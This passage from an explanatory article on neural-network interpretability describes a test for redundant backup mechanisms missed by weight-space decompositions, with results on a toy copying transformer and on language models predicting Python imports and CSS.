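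Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested for this problem in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their version of the method decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs and puts everything else into one remainder per weight matrix. A missed backup would end up among the inactive subcomponents or in the remainder.

Their test deletes the same subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model that contains only the active subcomponents. If the discarded material includes a backup for it, the deletion should do little damage in the full model and much more in the reduced one. They flagged a subcomponent when deleting it raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

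To check the test, they trained a small transformer with known redundancy to copy a number from 1 to 15. It had two attention layers with one head each. During training, they switched off each layer's contribution 40% of the time, always leaving at least one on, so the model learned to copy using either layer alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test flagged many of those the decomposition had found because their substitutes were in the remainder.

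They also applied the test to two decompositions of language models. In one, a 12-layer model completed "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with the usual abbreviations, and the decomposition appeared to capture all the relevant computation. The other extracted 1,638 subcomponents that the four-layer transformer uses to predict CSS, the language for styling web pages. A model made only of these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, but the test gave preliminary signs that some redundant mechanisms were missing.

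The test can also miss backups. It works only when the backup compensates almost completely in the full model and the deletion does measurable damage in the reduced one, and only a small fraction of subcomponents meet both conditions. A clean result, as in the 12-layer model, is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition is complete.

### Is the problem gone or only restated?

Directions handle some kinds of redundancy better than neurons do. They represent a computation split between identical neurons as one object, and they capture freedom, such as the choice of colour coordinates, that deleting neurons would not reveal. They do not help when either of two different mechanisms is enough to produce the same answer. Both routes in the copying model occupy real directions in its weights, but a method that looks for the fewest directions able to reproduce the output need not keep both.

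Requiring the decomposition of the XOR network to match logits instead of probabilities would recover some of what is missing. The decomposition could not discard any copy, because each adds 20 to the logit on the mixed inputs. But it would also have to keep many small contributions that hardly affect the predictions. The longer list may still be worthwhile for someone who wants to erase a fact from a model, because if they deleted only the first route to the fact, the model could still produce it through the second.
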